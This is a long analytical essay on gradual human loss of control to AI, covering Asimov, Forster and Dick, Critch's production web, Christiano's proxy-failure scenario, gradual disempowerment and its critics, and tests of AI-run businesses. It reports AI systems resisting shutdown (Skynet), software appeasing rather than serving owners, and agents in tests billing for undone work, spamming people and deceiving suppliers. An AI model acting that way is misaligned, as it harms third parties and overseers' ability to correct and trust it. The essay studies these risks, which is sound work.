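Even with proof, people would have had no way to reverse the arrangement. Any campaign against the Machines would need money, goods and jobs, and the Machines control the economy that supplies them. Switching them off would cause the disruption everyone wants to avoid. Calvin also suspects that Byerley is a robot, and nobody can check that either, because he has his body atomised when he dies.

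Byerley finds her conclusion horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. Humanity never had any real say in its future, she argues, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, climate and war. The Machines understand those forces, so people can at last avoid conflicts that once seemed inevitable. Calvin's historical claim is too strong, because people can have some control without having complete control, as in Chin and colleagues' example of the shepherd. In Bales's terms, the people of 2052 are comfortable but disenfranchised. Whether people should willingly hand over power in this way is still disputed.

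Calvin's optimism also depends on the Machines knowing what is good for humanity. She admits that she does not know what that is, and suggests it could be a pastoral society, a caste system or anarchy. She therefore could not tell a Machine that was succeeding from one that had gone badly wrong. The public had trusted a law that protected each human being. If she is right, the Machines now follow a law that lets them harm some people for the sake of the rest, and nobody approved the change.

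### An order nobody can cancel

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), reproduced in Fandom's *Autofac*, takes place after a world war. Early in the war, the Institute of Applied Cybernetics built a network of automatic factories to keep people supplied. The factories still deliver food and goods to the surviving settlements and are using up the planet's minerals. The survivors want to run industry themselves. The institute once completely controlled the network, but the war destroyed the knowledge of how to give it orders.

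A man called O'Neill has already broken through one factory's fence and stolen some data tapes, and the factory has since built a better fence. He and two companions now try to attract the network's attention through a delivery truck, but the truck doesn't register what they do as a refusal. When they smash the goods, it radios the factory and drops an identical load to replace them. They put that load back on the truck, which tips it off again because it has not completed its delivery.

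Next they drink the milk in front of the truck's sensors, spit it out and curse. This time the truck issues a form for reporting defects. O'Neill expects that if they chose a listed fault, the factory would test for it, find nothing and ignore them, so they write in the blank space that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled". The network has no test for this nonsense word, so it sends a representative, a machine that can hold a limited conversation.

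O'Neill tries to move the conversation from milk to shutting the network down. He defines "pizzled" as the condition of a product that nobody needs. The representative answers that people need milk, that there are no cows, and that the network owns all the equipment for making a substitute. Another person proposes making it themselves, and the representative replies that deliveries will continue until they find another supply. O'Neill finally says outright that the war is over and the network should stop. The representative explains that the shutdown procedure cannot begin "until network production merely duplicates outside production", and at present there is none.

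People cannot produce much outside the network, because it holds the machinery and consumes the raw materials. They would already need a good deal of control to meet the condition for taking it. Still, the rule has a reasonable purpose, because a factory that shut down whenever somebody asked could leave a town to starve or let an enemy halt production in wartime. Like Facebook's rule for its name servers, this rule fails in a situation its designers probably did not plan for.

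The survivors then beat the representative to pieces. A repair team collects the parts, and an identical machine comes through the door. It tells them that destroying equipment is wasteful when raw materials are so low, which gives O'Neill an idea. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of tungsten, so the survivors strip surgical instruments, tools and switches from the settlements and leave them in a heap where the two factories' search areas overlap. The factories fight over the heap, find allies and suspend all deliveries. This plan succeeds where the others failed because it makes the network's existing instructions conflict and does not require the network to accept a new one.

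Thirteen months later the local factory is in ruins, and the settlements that depended on it have coarse clothes, handmade tools and ragged fields of wheat. They have begun the outside production that the shutdown rule required, but only after the factories destroyed one another. O'Neill and a companion search the wreck for usable machinery and find one level still working. It is firing small capsules across the country, and the machinery inside each has started to build a miniature factory.

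Dick said in 1976 that he had been wondering whether fully automated factories might develop something like the survival instinct of living things. The story's events could happen without such an instinct, because a network with a standing order to produce and the means to repair itself could only carry out the order by rebuilding after it was destroyed.

### Three different repairs

A working off switch would have quickly solved the problem in "Autofac". It would not have helped Vashti, because her only choice would have been between a failing Machine and no Machine. Her world needed people who understood the Machine well enough to repair it, and some supplies that did not depend on it. Byerley had capable administrators and an expert adviser, but he lacked the evidence to decide whether to overrule the Machines. He needed stored answers, independent tests and designs that a human could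 inspect.

Chin and colleagues' four requirements for control help to distinguish these cases. Dick's survivors cannot change the network's goal. Vashti's neighbours can still sense faults, at least at first, but nobody can intervene to correct them. Byerley cannot tell whether the Machines' goals still match those people gave them. A town's waterworks could have all of these problems at once, and each would make the others harder to fix. Dependence makes it more harmful to break an order that nobody can cancel, as the survivors discover when the deliveries stop.

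### Rebellion plots

*The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels show a more visible loss of control. Skynet, a military computer network, starts a nuclear war, and the survivors fight its machines. In the 1991 sequel it attacks after its operators try to switch it off, so the films include a system that resists correction, which is missing from the recorded cases. But they also give people an obvious enemy, a date when the trouble began and a target to destroy. Vashti's friends do not realise they have lost anything, and Byerley might never have known if the errors had been a little smaller. Dick's survivors do destroy their target, but are left poorer. The 2004 film *I, Robot* gives the role of Asimov's Machines to a central computer whose robots confine people by force. This adds action but removes the original story's central difficulty, that nobody can be sure anything has happened.

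### Fiction as a way of exploring the future

Fiction can show how a single assumption would affect an ordinary day. Seegert describes Forster as extrapolating from the art and science of 1909, partly in answer to the technological optimism of the novelists Edward Bellamy and H. G. Wells. Forster's story includes details that a general argument about dependence might leave out, such as the smell of the bathwater and the wording of a reply to a complaint. Such details can expose a problem in a design. In “Autofac”, a wartime factory network should hand back control when people no longer need it, but Dick has its representative recite the exact rule for doing so, and the wording makes it clear that the rule will never be satisfied.

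A story can therefore show that a chain of events is coherent, and readers can look for a step that fails, but it cannot show that the chain is likely, because the author decides the facts. Calvin's reasoning works only if the Machines never malfunction, which Asimov establishes through an expert's statement. An investigator of a real system would suspect a malfunction first and might never reach her theory.

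Forster's “The Machine Stops” has been applied to so many later developments that its fit with any one of them is weak evidence that he foresaw it. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, traces how the story's meaning has changed with its audience. A 1966 BBC adaptation made it a comment on screen culture. Writers in the 1990s took it as a prediction of virtual reality and the World Wide Web. It was later read as a warning about gated communities, then as an allegory of globalisation and, after 2020, as a tale of pandemic lockdown.

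Plots also distort the subject, which is hard to avoid because a story needs characters readers can follow. One person therefore tends to understand what is going on. Kuno reads the signs of failure, Calvin deduces the Machines' purpose, and O'Neill finds the tungsten trick. In Robodebt, lawyers, officials, tribunal members and recipients each held some of the relevant knowledge, and it took a public inquiry to put it together. Fiction may therefore make a rescue by one clever person seem more likely than it is. Experiments on audiences could test how far stories change people's expectations.

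Readers also want to know when things went wrong. Forster's narrator dates the collapse of humanity from the failure of the beds, although by then people had been losing the ability to repair the Machine for generations. A town that gradually loses control of its waterworks may have no such clear turning point. Finally, authors often end a story with a catastrophe or a revelation. Long, partial recoveries, such as the years of litigation over Robodebt, are harder to dramatise.

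## The production web: companies that come to run without people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes ordinary companies that automate themselves one sensible decision at a time, until people can no longer stop them and eventually can no longer survive. He calls the resulting network of companies the production web. "Multipolar" means that power is spread among many AI systems and their owners, and no single system plans a takeover. Critch and Russell (2023) retold the story in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible.

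### From office software to a closed economy

The scenario begins with software firms selling "management assistants" that read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff, and soon it does most of the managers' work. One firm builds an engineering version, which can improve the management software. At this stage, a company that dislikes the results can presumably cancel its subscription.

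Within a few years, machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Living standards rise in nearly every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Some companies keep human workers on principle, but their rivals undercut them. A company that went back to human workers on its own would now go out of business, but a government could still make all the companies in its territory go back at the same time.

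Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight then start to trade mainly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. They prefer automated partners because those deals close faster. Together they have everything they need to keep operating without outside input. Their goals are a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The software learned these goals by imitating human executives, and nobody can read them in its parameters.

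So far the web has helped people. Critch and Russell place the inflection point here, and their characters barely notice it. Auditors find no records that a person could follow. In the 2021 version, the companies have also abandoned banks as too slow, so they leave no trail of payments. Board members cannot tell whether the machines are serving people or appeasing them. Lawyers struggle to show any harm, because the legal test is consumer welfare and goods are cheap and plentiful.

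By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals threaten human survival, the companies' sites are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need but machines don't. In the 2021 version, nobody can stop them. In the 2023 version, a shutdown is still possible, but in the best case it brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

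Intervention probably becomes impractical when the audits fail, well before anyone in the story admits it. Governments could still use force then, but officials would not know which companies to close or what else would stop working if they did. Later, they know they should act, but acting would cut off the food supply.

The story also assumes that companies always adopt the most efficient method available. One commenter on Critch's post objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. These delays could give a government years to act.

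### Two firms and their reviewers

An example with invented figures shows why companies might give up human oversight that they value. Two freight companies each make $10 million a year, and each pays people to review the contracts that its software negotiates. A company that drops review saves $2 million in wages. If its rival still reviews contracts, it also closes deals faster and takes $3 million of the rival's profit. But unreviewed contracts contain mistakes that hold up the ports both companies use, so each company that drops review costs itself and its rival $3 million each.

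| Annual profit | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A $10m, B $10m | A $4m, B $12m |
| **A drops review** | A $12m, B $4m | A $6m, B $6m |

If B keeps review, A makes 10 + 2 + 3 − 3 = $12 million by dropping it and $10 million by keeping it. If B drops review, A makes 10 + 2 − 3 − 3 = $6 million by dropping it too and $4 million by keeping it. Dropping review therefore earns A $2 million more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies drop review and make $6 million each, though both would prefer to have kept it and made $10 million each.

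Everyone in the example acts sensibly, and all the software follows its instructions. A $3 million fine for dropping review would solve the problem, because it exceeds the $2 million gain. So would a rule that made each company pay for all the damage it caused, including its rival's share. In Critch's story, neither remedy takes effect. The courts cannot establish harm, and countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their own rules or lose importance.

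### Why replacing one company changes little

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends towards the same result whichever participants carry out each step. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one person away.

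Suppose the board of company A keeps its reviewers on principle and makes $4 million while company B makes $12 million. Shareholders may replace A's board, or B may use its profits to buy A. Whoever runs A next faces the same payoffs. Critch therefore doubts that fixing or shutting down any one AI system or company would be enough, and he wants agreements that reduce the competitive pressure. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea and posts as tkgilbert, says that roles and market structure, such as monopolies, regulation and unions, explain the problem more than the actions of particular firms do.

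Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, because it keeps rewarding faster production and eliminating slower production, whoever the producer is. No person has to operate it. To make the point, he tells several versions of the story that all end the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do; in another, banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers. In the fastest version, trading programs go from their first deals to factories that build more factories in little more than a year, which Critch acknowledges is close to "Autofac".

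These variations clarify the claim but do not test it, since Critch chose every ending. The "flash crash" of 2010 is a real example of harm without a single culprit. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and, by Critch and Russell's account, cut the value of the American stock market by more than $1 trillion in minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage, so the crash supports the part of the story in which many systems together do something that nobody intended, but not the part in which recovery is impossible.

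### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), had described another slow loss of control two years earlier. In the first part of his *What failure looks like* (2019), the trouble comes from proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people want. A police force wants to prevent crime but can more easily measure how many crimes people report. It can lower that number by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and a system that learns by trial and error will use whatever works. The people who left the phone number off Robodebt's letters had found a similar way to keep down the number of calls.

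For a while people can correct such errors by noticing that a measure has gone wrong and choosing a better one. Christiano argues that as the systems become more complex, this job becomes too hard for unaided people, so they hand it to software, which again pursues something easy to measure. Eventually, millions of systems resist large reforms that would lower their scores. Investors still own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world.

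Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that delegating to something like 100 billion AI workers would be hard to undo because people would have no alternative workforce and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them.

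*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI could lead to a similar outcome. Companies that let AI guide their decisions outcompete those that refuse. AI-run operations then move so fast that only more AI can keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take over. Eventually, switching the systems off becomes too disruptive, as it would be with a power grid. Armed forces also come to depend on AI, because a force without it would be outmatched.

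Almost everyone depends on the power grid, and turning it off would do too much harm, yet engineers can still decide how it runs. Dependence makes a loss of control much more harmful, but doesn't necessarily cause one. For that, people must also lose the ability to redirect the system while it is running. The argument from dependence leaves this step out, and Critch and Christiano disagree about how it would happen.

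### Whether the machines must be misaligned

In the discussion that followed the 2021 post, Christiano objected that Critch's story only works if the machines have stopped doing what their owners want, which is an alignment failure after all. He argued that if each company's AI really served its shareholders, it would automate, trade and expand like the others, but would still hand over the proceeds when the shareholders asked for them. It would also warn the board that the economy was heading for disaster. If drinking water ran short, it would work as hard to secure water as it had to build factories.

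The two-firm example supports him here. Competition cuts each company's profit from $10 million to $6 million, but the owners still receive the $6 million and can spend it on water. The prisoner's dilemma explains why human review disappears, but not why the money stops reaching people.

One possible explanation is that companies that reinvest everything will outgrow those that spend some of their income on human needs. Christiano thinks this effect is far too slow to matter. He estimated that if the average saver reinvests 99 per cent of income and one person reinvests 95 per cent, that person's share of the economy will have fallen by about half when the economy has grown 10,000-fold. On the simplest model, in which growth is proportional to the savings rate, the person's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so the share falls by only about 31 per cent.

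Carl Shulman, another researcher, added that a handful of powerful governments could force a slowdown and are few enough to bargain with one another. They already regulate companies, and even invade countries, for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else, and would have the motive and the means to make a deal.

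Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. If 1 stands for perfect alignment, multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost nothing, so small departures from what people want could add up over many decisions. This holds only if nobody corrects the errors along the way, and Critch explained why people might not. At first, a company's automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. The software warns that it will then follow the directors' wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may make harder.

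Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner wants is a central example of misalignment. Critch was willing to use that word, so part of the disagreement was about vocabulary, but they still differed on what to work on. Christiano thought better alignment methods were the easiest way to reduce the danger, while Critch thought additional researchers would do more good by helping companies and countries to bargain. Critch also put the chance of extinction through a race between cultures to give up control at 10 per cent or more this century, against at most about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single AI system. These are personal judgements that Critch did not derive from a model.

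Christiano has the better argument about the ending, because owners who could still direct their companies would not let them use up the drinking water. Critch gives a plausible account of how owners might come to accept machines they cannot direct. Shulman himself said that competitive pressure is the main reason people would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, concluded that the story would not seem very plausible unless both coordination and alignment failed, and Critch agreed.

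An experiment could help to distinguish between the two accounts. Several AI-run companies, each with a human owner, would compete, trade with each other and draw on a shared resource such as a reservoir. The owners would order something costly, such as a return to human review. If the software reported honestly and obeyed every order, but the reservoir still ran dry because no owner would cut back first, that would support Critch's account. If the reservoir ran dry only where the software hid the shortage or ignored its orders, that would support Christiano's.

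Another participant in the discussion suggested that the effort needed to check a company's AI also matters. The main problem would be competition if a small team could do the check in a couple of days and boards skipped it to save time, but it would be alignment if checking took a large part of the human effort that went into training the system.

### Businesses run by AI agents

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested the simpler question of whether an AI agent can run a business at all. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in practical jobs, installed an AI-run vending business at Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic considered it a good preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of its agents had yet made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened, and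 the agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

A year later, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he did not think humans could do much better at running the vending machine. He also said that AI agents were hiring staff and passing government labour inspections. He was describing his own company's work, but agents have also made money in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra started with $500 and finished with an average of about $15,500.

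Starting a real business from scratch has gone much worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to stay idle for most of the test.

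Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, used newer models and stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents had bank accounts, could take payments and could create other agents to work for them, but could not send unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money. The Chinese outlet 新智元 counts 12 sales, 11 of them Claude's, in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Claude's businesses, one of which sold funeral programmes with same-day delivery, lost an average of $203 each. Astra calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable course, made no sales, and ranked first with a loss of $89 per business.

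Few human founders would make a profit in seventy-seven hours either, so the result is weak evidence of whether AI could manage an established company with customers and suppliers, which is where the production web begins. A test of office work may be more relevant. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI, none of six recent models met the standard the group expects of its own employees.

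People also kept control in these tests. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the false invoices immediately and disabled the agents' accounts, so its agents were still at the stage where an owner can cancel the subscription.

One simulation is more relevant to the dispute between Critch and Christiano. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three models ran vending machines, both alone and in competition at the same location. They did not collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories for negotiations, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. This kind of cheating makes money for the owner at a supplier's expense, so the owner has less reason to stop it than if the software were stealing from the company. Similarly, in the two-firm example, half the damage from dropping review falls on someone other than the firm that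 drops it.

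## Gradual disempowerment: the argument and its critics

Critch's production web is about companies, but in January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues made a broader argument that also covers culture and the state. They contend that humanity could permanently lose its influence over all three even if AI improves slowly, no machine seeks power, and every AI system does roughly what its owner asked. The argument has six steps, and critics have attacked it at several points.

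### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that large social systems, such as markets and governments, currently produce most of what people want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it. Kulveit and colleagues call such systems aligned, a word that researchers more often apply to AI. Systems that are aligned in this sense can still be unjust, and Kulveit and colleagues note that human demand still sustains a widespread trade in trafficked people.

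Their second claim is that this alignment has two sources. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other, implicit alignment, arises because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. For example, farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because they want wages, even if none of them cares whether he gets it. He can pay for it because somebody wants his work in turn.

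Governments need people too. A state that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. On this account, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both into democracies two generations later. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. Ideas also need human followers, so a movement that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. Nobody has ever lived in a society without this kind of dependence, so its effect is easy to overlook.

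A system can depend on people and still treat them badly. Slave plantations depended entirely on human labour, yet their owners treated the labourers with extreme cruelty. Kulveit and colleagues grant that systems which relied on people have still produced murder and genocide. They claim only that dependence set a limit, because people kept some influence and a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. That limit does little for the people who live through the collapse. Workers have probably gained more from being free to withhold their labour than from being needed, so the argument is stronger as one about bargaining power.

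### When machines can do the work

The third claim is that people will lose both kinds of influence as these systems rely on them less. Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved into more complicated jobs. AI may be able to do those jobs too.

In the economy, competition pushes companies to automate, as in the production web. A company can also copy an AI, run it without rest and avoid the minimum wage and social security contributions it would owe for an employee. People may also stop training for work that they expect machines to take over, which makes them less useful before the machines arrive. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of American output. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, households lose much of their influence over what the economy produces. Strikes also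 lose their force, because employers can use software instead.

In culture, AI offers cheap entertainment and endlessly patient company. Once machines also choose, summarise and pass on what people read, the ideas they tend to select and repeat may spread more easily. A small example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but an ideology that ruins its human followers might survive in the same way, because machines would keep spreading it.

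The state may come to draw its revenue from AI profits instead of its citizens' work. It may automate much of its police and army, so that fewer people can refuse an order, and it may use surveillance to prevent protests. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, citizens may need AI to find out what the law is.

The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and therefore depends less on its taxpayers. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison and argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are high-income countries whose citizens have little say in who governs them, so they are better examples of lost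 influence than of poverty. A drawback of the proposed tax is that a government that lived on it would depend on AI companies for its revenue.

An obvious objection is that people in democracies would still have votes, courts and constitutions. Norway struck oil in 1969 and has remained a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but lose their effect. Ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means, and an oversight board would need more AI to check the answers. Neither Norway nor Saudi Arabia settles the question, because both still need people to staff their ministries and armies. Norway's history does suggest that timing matters, since the country had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived.

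### Richer, with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

The difference depends on how fast the economy grows as labour's share of it falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then takes over most of the work, and labour's share drops to 10 per cent. The last column of the table shows how much land a year's wages can buy, assuming the amount of land is fixed and its price rises in line with total output.

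| | Output | Labour's share | Wages | Land that wages can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60 | 100% |
| Output grows tenfold | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 17% |
| Output triples | 300 | 10% | 30 | 17% |

If workers' share of the economy falls from 60 to 10 per cent, output has to grow sixfold to keep their wages where they were. If output grows tenfold, they earn two-thirds more than before. If it only triples, their wages halve.

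The land column is the same in both cases. Higher wages don't help a worker buy something in fixed supply if the other bidders' budgets have grown faster. Relative disempowerment could therefore become absolute. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Housing might become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

The starting share of 60 per cent is close to the real one. Kulveit and colleagues, using a series they downloaded in December 2024, say that labour's share of American output had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. That series includes an estimate of self-employed people's earnings as well as employees' pay. A series that counts only employees' pay gives a lower share, so comparing the two would show a fall even if nothing had changed. Anyone looking for a decline therefore has to follow one series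 over time.

Rising wages may also give workers a false sense of security. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a time as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

Another objection is that people can have income besides wages. In the tenfold case, 900 units go to whoever owns the machines, and if everyone owned an equal share, everyone would be rich. Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares, welfare payments or a universal basic income could keep people prosperous, but they doubt that owning capital would preserve people's power. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

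The aristocrats owned land, while the growth was in mills and railways. A modern investor can buy a small piece of every listed company, and so has a better chance of keeping up. Christiano's argument about savers in the production web dispute assumes this kind of investor. It would fail if the fastest-growing AI businesses never sold shares to the public, or if some AI systems in effect owned themselves, a possibility that Kulveit and colleagues raise. Capital also doesn't help people who have none, and those who have it need courts and police to protect it. The aristocrats lost their power to other people, who had no interest in abolishing property.

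### Harmful incentives and honest advisers

The fourth claim is that AI will pursue existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do. Companies already test different versions of a web page to see which one keeps visitors longest. An AI system could try far more versions and find psychological weaknesses that no designer had noticed.

Critics answer that good AI would also help people resist. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argued that AI with the right goals could increase people's control, and Christiano expected an honest system to warn its owners of a coming disaster. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system with its owner is not enough. A media company's AI can be honest with the company while making the company's product more addictive.

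They nevertheless propose AI delegates, which would represent individual people, as one remedy. A reader's own assistant could filter an addictive feed, explain a 2,000-page law or help thousands of like-minded people to organise. It would be less useful against a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or labour, because their protests could fail however well informed they were.

### How one loss leads to another

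The fifth claim is that the connections between institutions can spread harm, although people usually expect them to let one institution correct another, as when a government regulates a market. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to use their growing wealth in a similar way, which would make it easier to replace more workers.

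Remedies can shift the burden from one system to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income. That replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on the government they used to fund, which gives it economic power over them. If the government also protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they can read. And if voters are given more power over the government, whoever shapes culture also gains influence over it.

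These dangers are real but not inevitable. Retired people in many countries depend on state pensions, yet governments are reluctant to offend them because they vote in large numbers. People can therefore depend on the state and still influence it, at least while elections work and other people's taxes pay for the pensions.

### Whether people would resist

The most detailed attack on this part of the argument is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). It examines *Gradual Disempowerment* together with a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each change makes the next more likely. They leave out balancing feedback, which resists a change as it grows, as a thermostat does. The society they describe therefore slides towards catastrophe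 without meaningful opposition.

Jedlička blames technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička then describes several social processes that could change the outcome.

People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is true. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, public anger over job losses will depend on whether people blame AI for them, even if bad management was the real cause.

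Anger can become organised, as it did when English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12 and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters struck over the use of AI, and other opponents have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička imagines two political blocs forming. "AI-loyalists" would include the AI industry's owners and the workers whose livelihoods depend on it, while their opponents would come from groups that had lost jobs or independence to it.

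Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, and countries make different ones. Britain settled a dispute over incompatible railway gauges with an Act of Parliament in 1846, while the Civil War helped bring about a single gauge in the United States, which had used more than twenty. Jedlička expects countries to diverge in a similar way over AI. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government can intervene directly in the economy. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

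Finally, AI is entering people's private lives. In one experiment he cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. People who grow up with such companions may defend them. Others may feel that AI threatens a freedom they value and try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond what people can foresee or manage. A social singularity would occur when people reacted to that prospect strongly enough to redirect the development of AI, perhaps before the technology arrived. If many people believed a forecast of disempowerment, their reaction could prevent it from coming true.

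The critique is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about political conflict, but it overstates its case in saying that the feedback is only reinforcing. Kulveit and colleagues describe societies slowly developing "antibodies" to spam, propaganda and addictive media, and say that people can still intervene. They also consider revolt, but expect automated police to be able to stop it.

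Jedlička's own examples partly support Kulveit and colleagues. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. Resistance therefore has a better chance if it comes early, but if wages rise before they collapse, most workers may see no reason to resist until their labour has stopped mattering. However, people often react to what they expect, and Jedlička's critique is persuasive on that point.

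There are early signs of public opposition to AI, though disempowerment is not always the reason for it. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a survey from earlier that year in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. Opposition to higher bills could slow AI down, but it could also end if new power stations were built.

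Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. A failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades, and events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also warns that survivorship bias can make past escapes from technological traps seem reassuring, because only the societies that survived can look back on them. His paper gives no probabilities and does not turn its list of processes into a method for building scenarios.

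### When the loss is permanent

The last of the six claims is that if the economy, culture and state all drift away from human interests, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. The paper rates human influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective). A score of 0.1 would describe a bad situation without showing that it was permanent. Delegation alone does not meet the test either.

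Kulveit and colleagues think the loss would be permanent because people would no longer have the strikes, votes and revolts they would need to reverse it. That reasoning is sound for a society that has lost all of these but less convincing for one that has lost only some, and the argument does not identify the point of no return. Kulveit and colleagues list how to find such thresholds among the questions that still need research.

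The final step, from powerlessness to extinction, is the most speculative. It assumes that the systems people no longer influence would take land and energy that people need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues say only that this is plausible, but they also quote Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Like his earlier figures, this is a personal judgement.

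### Attempts at measurement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a smaller kind of disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude, using software designed to protect users' privacy. Two of the researchers then worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

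They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgements are not authentically his own, or his actions conflict with his values. Suppose a man has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince him that the forest is scrubland, pressure him into putting the economy first, or draft a public comment for him that misstates his opinion. The software rated each conversation's potential to cause these effects, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to do.

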